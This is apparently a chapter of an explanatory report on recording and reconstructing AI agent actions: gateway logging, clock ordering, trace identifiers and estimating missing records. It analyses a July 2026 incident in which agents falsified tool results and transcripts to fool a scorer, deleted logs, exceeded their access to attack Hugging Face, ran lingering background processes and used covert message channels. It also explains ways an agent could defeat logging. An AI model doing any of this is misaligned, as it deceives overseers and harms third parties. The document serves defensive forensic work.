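An operator can record an agent's actions in three main places: in the agent's own software, at a gateway, or in the operating system. A gateway is a server that requests must pass through on their way to other services. The operating system is the software that runs every other program on a computer, including the agent's.

| Place | What it can record | What it can miss | Who could falsify the record |
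|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Instructions, available reasoning, tool requests and results | A command that differed from the one requested; effects that no tool result returned | The operator; the agent, if its tools can change the software or the log |
| Gateway | The request, its destination, the account used and whether the gateway allowed it | Reasoning; actions within the agent's machine; traffic that takes another route | Anyone who controls the gateway |
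| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | Reasoning; the content of encrypted traffic; actions on other machines | Anyone with administrator access to the computer |

The agent's own software keeps the fullest record, but that record is the easiest for the agent to tamper with, since the agent may be able to edit files on the same machine.

A gateway can run on a separate machine, which makes its log harder for the agent to reach, but it records only the traffic that passes through it. In July, some of the agents' direct requests to Hugging Face were blocked, so the agents sent requests through the sandbox they had taken over. A gateway on OpenAI's side might have recorded the connection to the sandbox, but it would not have recorded the sandbox's own connection to Hugging Face.

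Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) point out in *CUSTOS* that a device that only watches encrypted traffic can see its timing, volume and endpoints, but not the content of requests. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can record more.

It also helps if the gateway can identify who is logged in. Srinivasan and Paramadilok designed a standard record for requests and checked how much of it they could fill in from five public security datasets. The two datasets with login identities supplied 64% and 75% of the information, weighted by importance. The three that described only network traffic supplied 18% to 30%.

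Attackers also target gateways. Srinivasan and Paramadilok cite 2024 attacks on Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway, in which the intruders deleted logs and could get past the product's integrity checks.

Operating-system records are especially useful for showing which command ran. When a program opens a file or starts another program, it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Logging software can record this without relying on the agent's description. But one tool call can cause hundreds of these events, and the records may not identify the tool call or the instance. An agent with administrator access could also turn off the logging, so it is safer to send the records to another machine as soon as the software writes them.

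The wholesaler could keep the transcript as a record of the agent's instructions and reasoning, and have the gateway record the same request number in its own log so that an investigator could match the two entries.

### CUSTOS, a design for recording at a gateway

CUSTOS is a proposed design for a gateway that preserves evidence in "zero trust" networks, where the gateway checks every request against a policy, even those from inside the organisation. Many of these networks also shut down suspicious programs automatically, which can stop an attack but destroys whatever was in the programs' memory.

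CUSTOS adds a component called the Forensic Management Point, which controls how much evidence the system records about each request:

- For every request, the gateway writes a routine record of about 445 bytes. It includes the action, its target, the gateway's decision, the version of the policy, a request number and whatever information is available about the user and device.
- For a suspicious request, the system also keeps a targeted record of about 7 kilobytes, with details of the login and session.
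- For some high-risk events, it instead makes a full capture. The design includes the program's memory, the files it could change and authorised recordings of its network traffic. In the tests, the memory alone came to about 259 megabytes.

The full capture could be particularly useful for investigating an AI agent. OpenClaw does not store the text it assembles for the model's context window, but some of that text might still be in the program's memory. However, Srinivasan and Paramadilok did not test CUSTOS on AI agents, and earlier work on AutoGen's memory recovered only parts of the model's answers.

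Saving the memory for every request would be impractical. Srinivasan and Paramadilok estimate that it would take about 352 petabytes of storage in their model of a system with 500 requests per second, compared with about 46 terabytes for CUSTOS. The routine records reduced the number of requests the gateway could handle by only 1.9% to 3.0% in their most reliable measurements.

#### How CUSTOS protects its records

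CUSTOS puts routine records in a hash chain and signs the latest hash after every 1,000 records. It keeps the signing key and the stored evidence separate from the machines it monitors.

In 1,000 trials, Srinivasan and Paramadilok tampered with a log of 10,000 records by changing a field, deleting a record or replacing the account responsible for an action. The next signature exposed the change every time. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test is mainly evidence that they implemented the method correctly. The test doesn't cover theft of the signing key or false records that enter the chain before it is signed.

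The interval between signatures would need adjusting for AI agents. If a log is signed every 1,000 records, a system that handles 500 requests per second signs it every two seconds. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would take almost three hours to produce 1,000 records, and during that time someone who controlled the log could rewrite the unsigned ones. If the log covered only a few agents, it would be better to sign it at a fixed time interval, such as every minute.

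#### What the tests of CUSTOS found

Most of the experiments concerned the timing of memory captures. The researchers recovered the evidence in all 1,000 trials in which CUSTOS delayed the shutdown until the capture was complete, but in none of the 1,000 trials in which they started the capture and shut down the program at the same moment.

One experiment compared CUSTOS with a system that saved the program's memory every one or two seconds. Both recovered data that had been in memory since the program started, but only CUSTOS recovered a network connection that the attacker had just opened, and it did so in all 200 trials. The typical delay before shutdown was 0.14 seconds.

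This protection fails if the program erases its memory or exits before the capture finishes. In the tests, a program could erase its memory in about 3 milliseconds or exit in about 7, while a capture took about 65. An agent that can run commands may be able to stop its own software, and an investigator would then have to rely on the routine record the gateway had already written.

An attacker could also use up CUSTOS's allowance for full captures by triggering many alarms. In a simulation with one shared allowance, the system captured 1.5% of the genuine incidents in one dataset and 10.2% in another. Giving each account its own allowance raised these figures to 66.7% and 80.6%. The improvement shrank as the attacker used more accounts, which could be a problem if hundreds of agent instances each have their own account.

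Srinivasan and Paramadilok did not test CUSTOS in a working organisation, use it to reconstruct an incident from several sources, or test what happens if the Forensic Management Point or the evidence store fails. Their prototype ran the recording component alongside the gateway, so an intruder who controlled the gateway could suppress or falsify records before they entered the hash chain, and a crash could destroy records that the gateway had not yet sent to storage. The experiments are good evidence about the order in which to capture memory and shut down a program, at least on the machines tested. It is still unknown whether the resulting records would be enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did.

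### The falsified tool results of July 2026

During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents deliberately falsified parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). A different command ran in place of the recorded one, and the transcript showed its output as the recorded command's result. One transcript shows a command that should have printed a particular word, followed by a different word that the agent had chosen as a test.

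All the falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and were obvious once someone looked at them. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher. The AI model they used to search the transcripts missed several cases they knew about, and many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets.

Wijk and colleagues also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many results to achieve some further goal, but found neither. This is only moderate evidence that none occurred, since successful falsification would be hard to see in a transcript. They argue that there is a large gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that leaves no trace, so they would have expected to find some intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it is weakened because their search had already missed some of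 the simple cases.

The evidence was so easy to recognise partly because of the agents' motive. They wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. Whenever they explained their interest in falsifying transcripts, their aim was to deceive this scorer, not a human investigator. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and by less strict estimates around 50% did.

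The agents made no similar attempt to disguise their reasoning. An investigator could therefore read an agent's plan to falsify a result in the same transcript as the false result, and could also see the preparations. This would be harder for a customer who receives only a summary of the model's reasoning, or for anyone investigating an agent that had learned to hide its intentions.

The agents also tried to change records after the software had written them. Some realised they could edit or delete log files in their own containers, but concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. A few deleted the files anyway. Wijk and colleagues agree that the local files were probably not the copies a scorer would have read. This is a good reason to keep an agent's transcript somewhere its tools can't reach.

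Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the transcripts had been successfully edited later, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and the investigators did not have the transcripts from that break-in. If OpenAI had put each transcript in a hash chain and regularly given the latest hash to an outside party, the investigators could have checked whether a transcript had been changed during that period. This check would not have exposed the false tool results, because they were already false when they entered the transcript. Finding those would have required a separate record from the machine that ran the commands.

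Agents may also have altered the message board. They sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed. The researchers think it unlikely that such changes materially affected the copy they used, partly because the agents had little reason to make them. But the researchers can't exclude changes on 19 July, when the agents had administrator access and OpenAI had not yet made its copy.

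## How are records from different machines put into one order?

Investigators usually start by converting every timestamp to one time zone and sorting the records. This works only if every record has a time and the clocks agree closely enough. If they don't, investigators can use the messages the machines sent one another, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. Some systems also attach a shared identifier to related records.

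### Clock error

Computer clocks run slightly fast or slow, so a timestamp gives only a range of times in which an event could have happened. Suppose server A, whose clock is accurate to within 2 seconds, logs an event at 12:00:03, and server B, whose clock is accurate to within 5 seconds, logs another at 12:00:08. A's event happened between 12:00:01 and 12:00:05, and B's between 12:00:03 and 12:00:13, so either could have happened first.

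The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but A's event probably came first. If every moment in each interval is equally likely and the errors are independent, the chance that B's event came first is 5%.

A message between the servers can show which event came first. If A's event was sending the message and B's was receiving it, A's event came first. If B's event was sending it and A's was receiving it, B's event came first despite its later timestamp, and both events happened between 12:00:03 and 12:00:05.

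A request and its reply also show how far apart two clocks are. In the wholesaler example, the mail company's log had the customer list leaving at 09:02, but the storage company's log had the agent fetching it at 09:04. Suppose the wholesaler and the storage company both have exact times for the fetch:

| Event | Wholesaler's clock | Storage company's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's computer sends the request | 09:02:10.0 | |
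| Storage server receives the request | | 09:04:10.3 |
| Storage server sends the file | | 09:04:10.5 |
| Wholesaler's computer receives the file | 09:02:10.9 | |

The storage server must have received the request after the wholesaler's computer sent it, so the server's clock is at most 120.3 seconds ahead of the wholesaler's. The wholesaler's computer must have received the file after the server sent it, so the server's clock is at least 119.6 seconds ahead. The fetch therefore happened at about 09:02:10 by the wholesaler's clock. If the mail company's clock agrees with the wholesaler's and the email left at 09:02:40, then it left about 30 seconds after the fetch, and the records are consistent without assuming that the agent had an earlier copy of the file.

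The correction is reliable only around the time of the exchange, because a clock can drift or someone can reset it. Repeating the calculation with several exchanges is safer over a long incident.

### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. He wrote a → b for "a happened before b" and gave three rules:

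1. If a and b are events in the same process (one running program) and a came first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If the rules give neither a → b nor b → a, the events are concurrent. No chain of messages connects them, though they may have happened at different times. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no defined order. Lamport also showed how to arrange all the events in a single list, but the order of concurrent events in that list is arbitrary. A numbered timeline in an incident report can also make an arbitrary order look established unless its author marks the entries that could be swapped.

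A vector clock lets software record this partial order as it runs. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system*, dates the idea to work by Mattern in 1989. Each machine keeps a list of counters, one for every machine, and adds 1 to its own counter at each event. It includes the list in every message it sends. The receiving machine compares the incoming list with its own, keeps the larger number for each machine, and then adds 1 to its own counter.

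Event a happened before event b if none of a's counters is larger than b's and at least one is smaller. In this example, the counters are for the wholesaler (W), the storage company (S) and the mail company (M), in that order:

| Event | What happens | Counters (W, S, M) |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | The agent requests the customer list | (1, 0, 0) |
| S1 | The storage server receives the request and delivers the file | (1, 1, 0) |
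| W2 | The agent receives the file | (2, 1, 0) |
| W3 | The agent emails the file | (3, 1, 0) |
| M1 | The mail server accepts a second email from the supplier | (0, 0, 1) |
| M2 | The mail server receives the agent's email | (3, 1, 2) |

S1 happened before M2, because each of S1's counters is equal to or smaller than the matching counter in M2. S1 and M1 are concurrent, because S1 has higher counters for the wholesaler and the storage company, while M1 has a higher one for the mail company. Only timestamps could put these two events in order, and only if the clock errors are small enough.

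No chain of messages leads from M1 to S1, so the second email can't have prompted the delivery of the file, unless it influenced the agent through an unrecorded route.

Ordinary server logs don't include vector clocks, so investigators usually have to apply Lamport's rules themselves by matching requests with replies. Vector clocks would also be unwieldy for a large group of agents, because every message needs one counter per agent. With 1,200 agents on the July message board, each message would have needed 1,200 counters.

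Matching records can also expose an event with no recorded cause. Srinivasan and Paramadilok cite the intrusions linked to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The attackers forged login tokens that let them sign in to cloud services as any user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended comparing cloud sign-ins with records from the organisation's own login systems. A sign-in with no matching earlier login event suggests a forged token or a missing record.

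### Trace identifiers

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by details such as account, network address, file name and approximate time. This is difficult when an agent makes hundreds of similar requests a minute.

A trace identifier makes matching easier. Software creates a long random number for the first request in a job and copies it into every request that follows from it. Each service then stores the number in its own records. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, sets the format. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses a value of this kind:

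`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which is the same throughout the job.
- The next 16 characters identify the operation that made this particular request.
- `01` indicates that the sender may have stored its part of the trace.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for records. It calls the record of one operation a span. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. The parent must have started before the child, so the investigator can tell which of the two started first even if the clocks disagree. Two children of the same parent may have run in either order, or at the same time.

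OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for agents' operations, such as `invoke_agent` for starting an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A span can include the agent's name and version, the conversation ID and the model that produced the response. Software should omit instructions and messages unless the operator opts in. A standard trace may therefore show when the wholesaler's agent used a tool but not the email it had just read.

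Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that OpenTelemetry's conventions were still in development. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry says existing software should not switch to newer conventions by default. An investigator may therefore find both names in the records of one incident and should search for both.

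### Where the link between records breaks

A trace identifier works only if every service passes it on. The storage company could ignore the wholesaler's identifier and create its own, or store it but refuse to share its logs. Even two companies that cooperate can fail to connect their records. The documentation for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, warns that one side might put the identifier in the field `_meta.traceparent` while the other looks for it in `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Both protocols now specify the shorter name.

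An attacker has no reason to pass on an identifier, so victims such as Hugging Face usually have to match records by other details.

#### Background jobs

A program may put a job in a queue for another program to run later. Unless the software stores the trace identifier with the job, the second program starts a new trace. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes one solution, a wrapper that keeps the tracing information attached to each item as it moves between parts of the program.

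An agent can also create its own background job. During the July incident, one agent started a process that posted to the message board whenever someone ran `tar`, a program for bundling files. One of these posts appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Wijk and colleagues traced it to the agent by finding the tool call that had started the process. They think the agent was probably still running and that the end of its transcript is missing.

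#### Messages outside the recorded channel

Tracing software follows the connections that its developers anticipated. In July, the agents communicated mainly by creating folders in the package repository, with the message in the folder's name. If one agent created a folder and another listed the repository's contents, ordinary tracing software would record two unrelated jobs.

The agents' messages partly solved this problem. They usually contained a sender's name and often a label for replies, which Wijk and colleagues used to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators also found agents communicating through an outside file service, Hugging Face datasets and other fields in the repository. A message in any of these places could explain why an agent changed course when nothing on the main board explained it.

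#### Sampling

Many companies store only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps 1% at random, there is a 99% chance that it discarded the trace of any given job. If three companies each keep 10% and choose independently, all three will have kept only one trace in 1,000. The flag at the end of the identifier lets the later companies keep the same traces as the first one.

Software often decides at the start of a job whether to keep its trace. OpenTelemetry lists the information that should be available by then, including the type of operation, the requested model and the server's address. Nobody can tell from this information that the agent will later open a malicious email. Other systems wait until the job has finished and keep the traces with errors. That might not help the wholesaler, whose agent sent the customer list without any error.

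A sample can still show the general course of a long attack. If Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions had each been a separate trace, a 1% sample would have contained about 176 of them. An investigator could probably have used those to identify the busiest day, but not to follow one agent's work from start to finish.

### How the July investigators dated the agents' actions

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing capacity, so they estimated them.

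Agents sometimes saw the real time while they worked, for example when they ran a command that printed the date or received a web page whose server included the current time in its reply. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for these times. They used a time only if it came from the result of the relevant tool call, and they rejected times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or its start and end times. Agents often learned the time through internet access they weren't supposed to have, so a properly isolated agent's transcript would probably contain fewer known times.

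They then interpolated, which means that they estimated the times between two known points by assuming a steady pace. If entry k lies between entries a and b, whose times are known, its estimated time is:

`t_k = t_a + (k - a) / (b - a) × (t_b - t_a)`

Suppose the agent saw the time at entry 100 (14:00) and at entry 160 (14:10). Entry 130 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. But if the agent spent eight of those ten minutes on one slow download soon after entry 100, it reached entry 130 at about 14:09. The estimates are based on equal time between entries, so a single slow action can make those for nearby entries inaccurate.

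The investigators could not interpolate before the first known time or after the last, because there was a known time on only one side. If at least four nearby known times fitted a straight line well, they extended that line. Otherwise, they used the transcript's approximate start or end time. In some cases, they also used the time of an agent's first post on the message board.

Container resets could also erase recent entries from a transcript and return the agent to an earlier state, after which the number of entries no longer matched the time that had passed. Wijk and colleagues adjusted for this, but OpenAI redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

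#### How accurate the estimates were

To test the method, the investigators removed a known time, estimated it from the others and compared the estimate with the real value. They did this about 139,000 times:

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| Share of estimates within 5 minutes | 99.8% |
| Fifth-largest error | About 20 minutes |
| Largest error | About 9 hours |

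These results probably overstate the accuracy of a typical timestamp, because the test could use only moments with a known time nearby on each side. Known times tend to occur in clusters. If an agent checked the clock ten times in two minutes and then worked for six hours without seeing it, most of the actions that needed dating would be in the six hours, but the two minutes would supply up to eight easy tests and the six hours almost none.

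Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say it would have been better to remove each known time in turn and apply their full method, including the parts for the beginnings and ends of transcripts. Even that test would have covered only moments when an agent saw the time.

They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time at that moment, and the estimates were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten actions fell between known times, and the estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes.

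This second check is valuable because the correct times came from OpenAI's records rather than from the transcripts. But ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in five were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still have about an 11% chance of including no bad estimates. The sample also left out actions before the first known time or after the last, and the investigators expect some of those estimates could be wrong by hours.

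### Which conclusions survive timing errors

The main phases of the July attack were far enough apart for these errors to make little difference. Wijk and colleagues give the following approximate times:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:40 | |
| The same agent reads files on a Hugging Face server by uploading a malicious dataset | 11 July, 04:40 | 19 hours |
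| Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:00 | 11 hours 20 minutes |
| Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running | 12 July, 01:30 | 9 hours 30 minutes |

Every gap between these events is longer than the largest error in the 139,000 tests. Two large errors in opposite directions could still reverse a pair of events, but the order doesn't depend on a single timestamp. Hundreds of agents changed their activity on the message board in response to these events.

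Small timestamp errors would also have little effect on Hugging Face's daily totals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 reconstructed actions for 11 July and 3,892 for 12 July, the next-busiest day. If the actions on 11 July were spread evenly, only about 53 would fall within five minutes of midnight at either end of the day. Even if all of those belonged to another date, 11 July would still be by far the busiest day.

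Conclusions about events within a few minutes of each other are less secure. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned others to stop a risky experiment on the software that ran their tool calls, because the volunteers had gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. The most in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours was four. This fits the theory that the experiment had crashed the volunteers, but the transcripts' end times were only approximate, and an error of a minute or two could move several agents into or out of the five-minute period. The investigators did not confirm the cause.

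The estimated times are least reliable for showing who discovered something first. On the afternoon of 9 July, one agent announced a way to falsify the results of tool calls. At least three others appear to have falsified results somewhat earlier, but their methods did not spread widely. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds after succeeding, probably because it had crashed its own machine. The other two may not have published usable instructions, or the estimated times may be wrong and they may not have been earlier. The investigators also found an apparent case from before the message board existed, but they now believe it was an error.

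It is often easier to establish whether one agent copied another, because each transcript preserves the order of the agent's own actions. Wijk and colleagues traced the spread of mailboxes, folders where agents could leave messages for a particular recipient. The earliest they know of dates from 21:13 UTC on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created another. Its reasoning shows that it thought it was introducing a new convention, although the times alone might suggest that it had copied the idea.

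Several hours later, an agent looked inside another agent's mailbox about seven minutes after that mailbox was created, decided to use the same convention, and made its own. Some of the estimated times could be wrong by more than seven minutes, but the evidence of copying would still hold because the agent's transcript records it reading the other mailbox before creating its own.

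## How can an investigator estimate what is missing?

Putting records in order often shows that some are missing, for example when an agent replies to a message that no log contains. Other gaps leave no sign, but an investigator can estimate their size by comparing two sets of records of the same events. This estimate also affects how much weight to give to an event's absence from a log.

### Gaps that show themselves

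Four signs of a gap are fairly easy to check for:

- A jump in sequence numbers. If the wholesaler's software numbers its records and the log goes from 1042 to 1045, two records are probably missing. Some databases skip a number whenever they abandon an operation, so the investigator should first check how often this happens on an ordinary day.
- A tool call without a result. The agent may have crashed while it was waiting, or the software may have lost the result. The action could still have taken place. If the request was to send an email, the mail company's log may show whether it left.
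- A child record without its parent. A record can contain the identifier of a parent operation that appears in none of the logs. The parent's record may be with another company, or the software may have kept only a sample.
- An effect without a cause. If the customer list turns up in a stranger's mailbox and no log shows anyone sending it, at least one record is missing.

Agents had to split files into short pieces to post them on the July message board, so the 5,855 files that Wijk and colleagues identified were spread over more than a million numbered entries. They decoded 4,489 of the files and classed the other 1,366 as incomplete or corrupted. Some file names included the expected number of pieces, which matched the number on the board in the vast majority of cases. In some of the exceptions, an agent seems to have stopped partway through sending the file. A missing piece therefore doesn't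 show that anyone deleted a record, since the agent may never have posted it.

Messages with no recorded cause revealed a different kind of gap. When a container reset erased the latest entries in a transcript, the agent also lost its memory of them, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent's reasoning shows it finding messages it had written but did not remember sending.

### A gap that nobody noticed

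Customers of OpenAI's API can consult an audit log of administrative changes, such as the creation of an access key. From November 2025 to 19 February 2026, this log was missing records of 18 types of event. OpenAI (2026) explained that its engineers had split one large service into several smaller ones, and one of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit records, so it dropped them. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the error. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of records, and it learned of the problem from customer complaints.

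OpenAI fixed the fault within about two and a half hours of opening an incident, but it could restore only part of the missing data. The restored records don't show who made each change or from which network address, because OpenAI had not stored those details anywhere else. A customer investigating a stolen account might therefore learn that someone had created a key in December, but not who. For six types of event, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest update to each item.

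The four signs above might not have revealed this gap. Sequence numbers would have helped only if the software had assigned them before the step that failed. If it had assigned them afterwards, the remaining records would have had consecutive numbers.

A fall in log volume would have been a better clue, but mainly for OpenAI. A small customer that averages one administrative change a month, at random times, has about a 5% chance of making none in three months, so an empty log would not be very suspicious. For a customer that averages ten changes a month, the chance is practically zero, and across all of OpenAI's customers the drop would have been obvious. OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event.

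It also advised affected customers to consult their own records of logins and changes. A customer with such records can check which events appear in both logs and use the overlap to estimate how many appear in neither.

### Estimating the total from two logs

This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. In an investigation, the two logs take the place of the two catches.

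Suppose one log holds 800 events from an incident, a second holds 500, and 400 events appear in both. The first log therefore holds 400 of the second log's 500 events, or 80%. If the second log's events are typical of the whole incident, the first log should hold about 80% of all the events. Since it holds 800, the total is about 1,000. In general:

`N = n1 × n2 / m = 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000`

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of events in the two logs, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. The two logs together contain 800 + 500 − 400 = 900 different events, so about 100 are in neither.

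If the method's assumptions hold, this estimate would usually fall within about 30 events of the true total. The assumptions are a bigger problem than this chance error. The most important one is that the logs are independent, meaning that being in one log makes an event neither more nor less likely to be in the other.

#### When both logs miss the same events

Two logs often have the same weak spot. In the next example, an agent contacts a victim 1,500 times, half of them directly and half through an outside service that disguises where the request came from. Both logs are worse at capturing the disguised requests:

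| | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| In the first log | 600 (80%) | 150 (20%) | 750 |
| In the second log | 450 (60%) | 75 (10%) | 525 |
| In both logs | 360 | 15 | 375 |

The formula gives 750 × 525 / 375 = 1,050 events, although there were 1,500. The logs together contain 900 events, so the investigator would conclude that 150 were missing when the real number was 600.

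The estimate is too low because most of the second log's events are direct requests, which the first log captures well. The first log contains 71% of the second log's events but only 50% of all events, so it appears more complete than it is.

If the investigator can tell the two kinds of request apart, calculating a separate estimate for each solves the problem. The direct requests give 600 × 450 / 360 = 750 and the disguised ones give 150 × 75 / 15 = 750, both correct. A third log can also help reveal the problem. The investigator takes the events in the third log and checks whether the first log captured a larger share of those the second log captured than of those the second log missed. If so, the first two logs probably tend to miss the same kind of event. But if a kind of event is missing from every log, no calculation based on those logs will reveal it.

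The estimate can also be too high if each log tends to capture what the other misses, or if the investigator fails to recognise two records of the same event. Suppose the investigator in the first example missed 40 of the 400 matches because the clocks disagreed. The estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,111, and the estimated number missing from 100 to 171. The investigator also has to count the same kind of event in both logs, and so can't directly compare a transcript's tool calls with the many operating-system records that each call produces.

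#### What Hugging Face's total means

On 16 July, Hugging Face described its records as the "full attacker action log", but in its later timeline, which Schneier quotes, it counted only the actions "that we were able to recover". That count is not a capture-recapture estimate of the total. To make one, an investigator would need to know how many actions were in the sandbox's logs, how many Hugging Face could identify from its own logs alone, and how many were in both.

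Even then, the estimate would probably be too low. According to OpenAI, one agent built a web page that requested data from Hugging Face with a stolen credential. The agent had a public screenshot service open the page, then read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would probably show only a request from the screenshot service, which would be hard to recognise as part of the attack. The sandbox's logs might show none of this, because the agent could do it all without using the sandbox. Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 actions is therefore best treated as a minimum.

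### How complete the July 2026 transcripts were

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by picking random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the tool call that had written each one. If they found the source of 90 out of 100 messages, the transcripts probably covered about 90% of the activity on the board. Capture-recapture uses the same reasoning, but estimates a total instead of a share.

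#### The first set of transcripts

OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, about 80 at first and about 200 later. It found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to the vulnerabilities the agents used or to Hugging Face's internal systems.

For the first test, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages, leaving out pieces of files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. For a larger test, OpenAI then narrowed 2,000 random messages down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these to an agent in the set. The search had missed some writers, so the true share was probably a little higher. OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%.

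Most messages about the intrusion therefore came from agents missing from the set, even though it was chosen for its connection to the intrusion. Counting the participants from that set would have given at most 285, when there were about 700. Because of the gaps, Wijk and colleagues also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project until they had more transcripts and learned that it was an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent throughout.

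#### The final set

On 15 August, Wijk and colleagues returned to OpenAI to examine a much larger set of transcripts. This time OpenAI had searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents began their messages with. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some had been in the first set, and together the two sets contained about 1,300.

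This search was broader because it didn't depend on knowing how the attack worked. An agent that used the board would normally have the address in its transcript, whatever it did next.

Capture-recapture requires two logs that record the same population. An investigator can't use it on the two sets here, because one search looked for signs of an intrusion and the other looked for users of the board. The sizes of the sets imply an overlap of about 180 transcripts, which would give a meaningless total of almost 1,900.

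Wijk and colleagues instead repeated the tracing test with 100 new messages, using an AI agent to search the transcripts for the source of each one. The agent found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and the likely author in six more, but could not find an author for the last.

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 15 | Author found for 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
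| About 285, OpenAI's more thorough search | The same 15 | Author found for 6 (40%) | 16–68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 | Author found for 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 | Writing action found for 93 | 86–97% |
| About 1,300 | 100 | Writing action or likely author found for 99 | 95–100% |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals, calculated here from the published counts. They contain every true share reasonably compatible with the result. For example, if the transcripts contained 86% of the writing actions, a random sample of 100 would include 93 or more only about 2.5% of the time. The intervals account for chance variation in the sample, but not for mistakes by the AI agent that did the tracing.

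The sample of 15 was too small to show much more than that the first set was seriously incomplete. The final test is far more informative. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. Those are reasonable best estimates, but the final test's sample alone is also compatible with about 95% and 86%, respectively.

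The difference between 93 and 99 is mostly due to incomplete transcripts. One message appeared half an hour after its author's transcript ended, and another appeared two hours after. Others came from periods that a container reset had erased. The researchers' table of reasons adds up to 101 messages, perhaps because it lists one message twice, but this makes little difference to the estimates.

### What the tracing test could not detect

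#### Agents that posted little or nothing

The test sampled messages, so it could not include an agent that read the board but never posted. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board at all would be missing from both the sample and OpenAI's second search.

Agents that rarely posted were also unlikely to appear in the sample. The board had about 63,000 messages that were not files. If an agent missing from the transcripts had written ten of them, a sample of 100 had less than a 2% chance of including even one. If 1% of the messages came from missing agents, those 630 or so messages could have come from one busy agent or a hundred quiet ones. The test is therefore good evidence of what share of messages came from missing agents, but much weaker evidence of what share of agents are missing.

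#### Messages in other places

The test checked the transcripts against the board, so it can't show whether the board was complete. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the repository. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with their understanding but did not check it carefully. The researchers' searches suggest that channels outside the repository carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but the researchers give no percentage.

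An investigator could check whether the board is complete by searching it for the messages that agents sent according to their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, while the board held just over 70,000 messages and files. The list includes duplicates and probably many messages that agents tried to post but could not, for example because they were too long, so the difference does not show that 40,000 messages are missing.

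#### Activity lost in container resets

Wijk and colleagues made a separate estimate of how much activity the resets had erased. They started with resets whose length they could estimate fairly confidently and assumed that the others were similar. This gave a loss of 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They believe this overstates the lost activity and put the real figure at 3–4%.

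That would fit the tracing test, in which some of the about 6% of messages with a likely author but no recorded action came from transcripts that had ended early. But OpenAI redacted the reasons for reducing 7.5% to 3–4%, so outsiders can't judge whether the reduction was justified.

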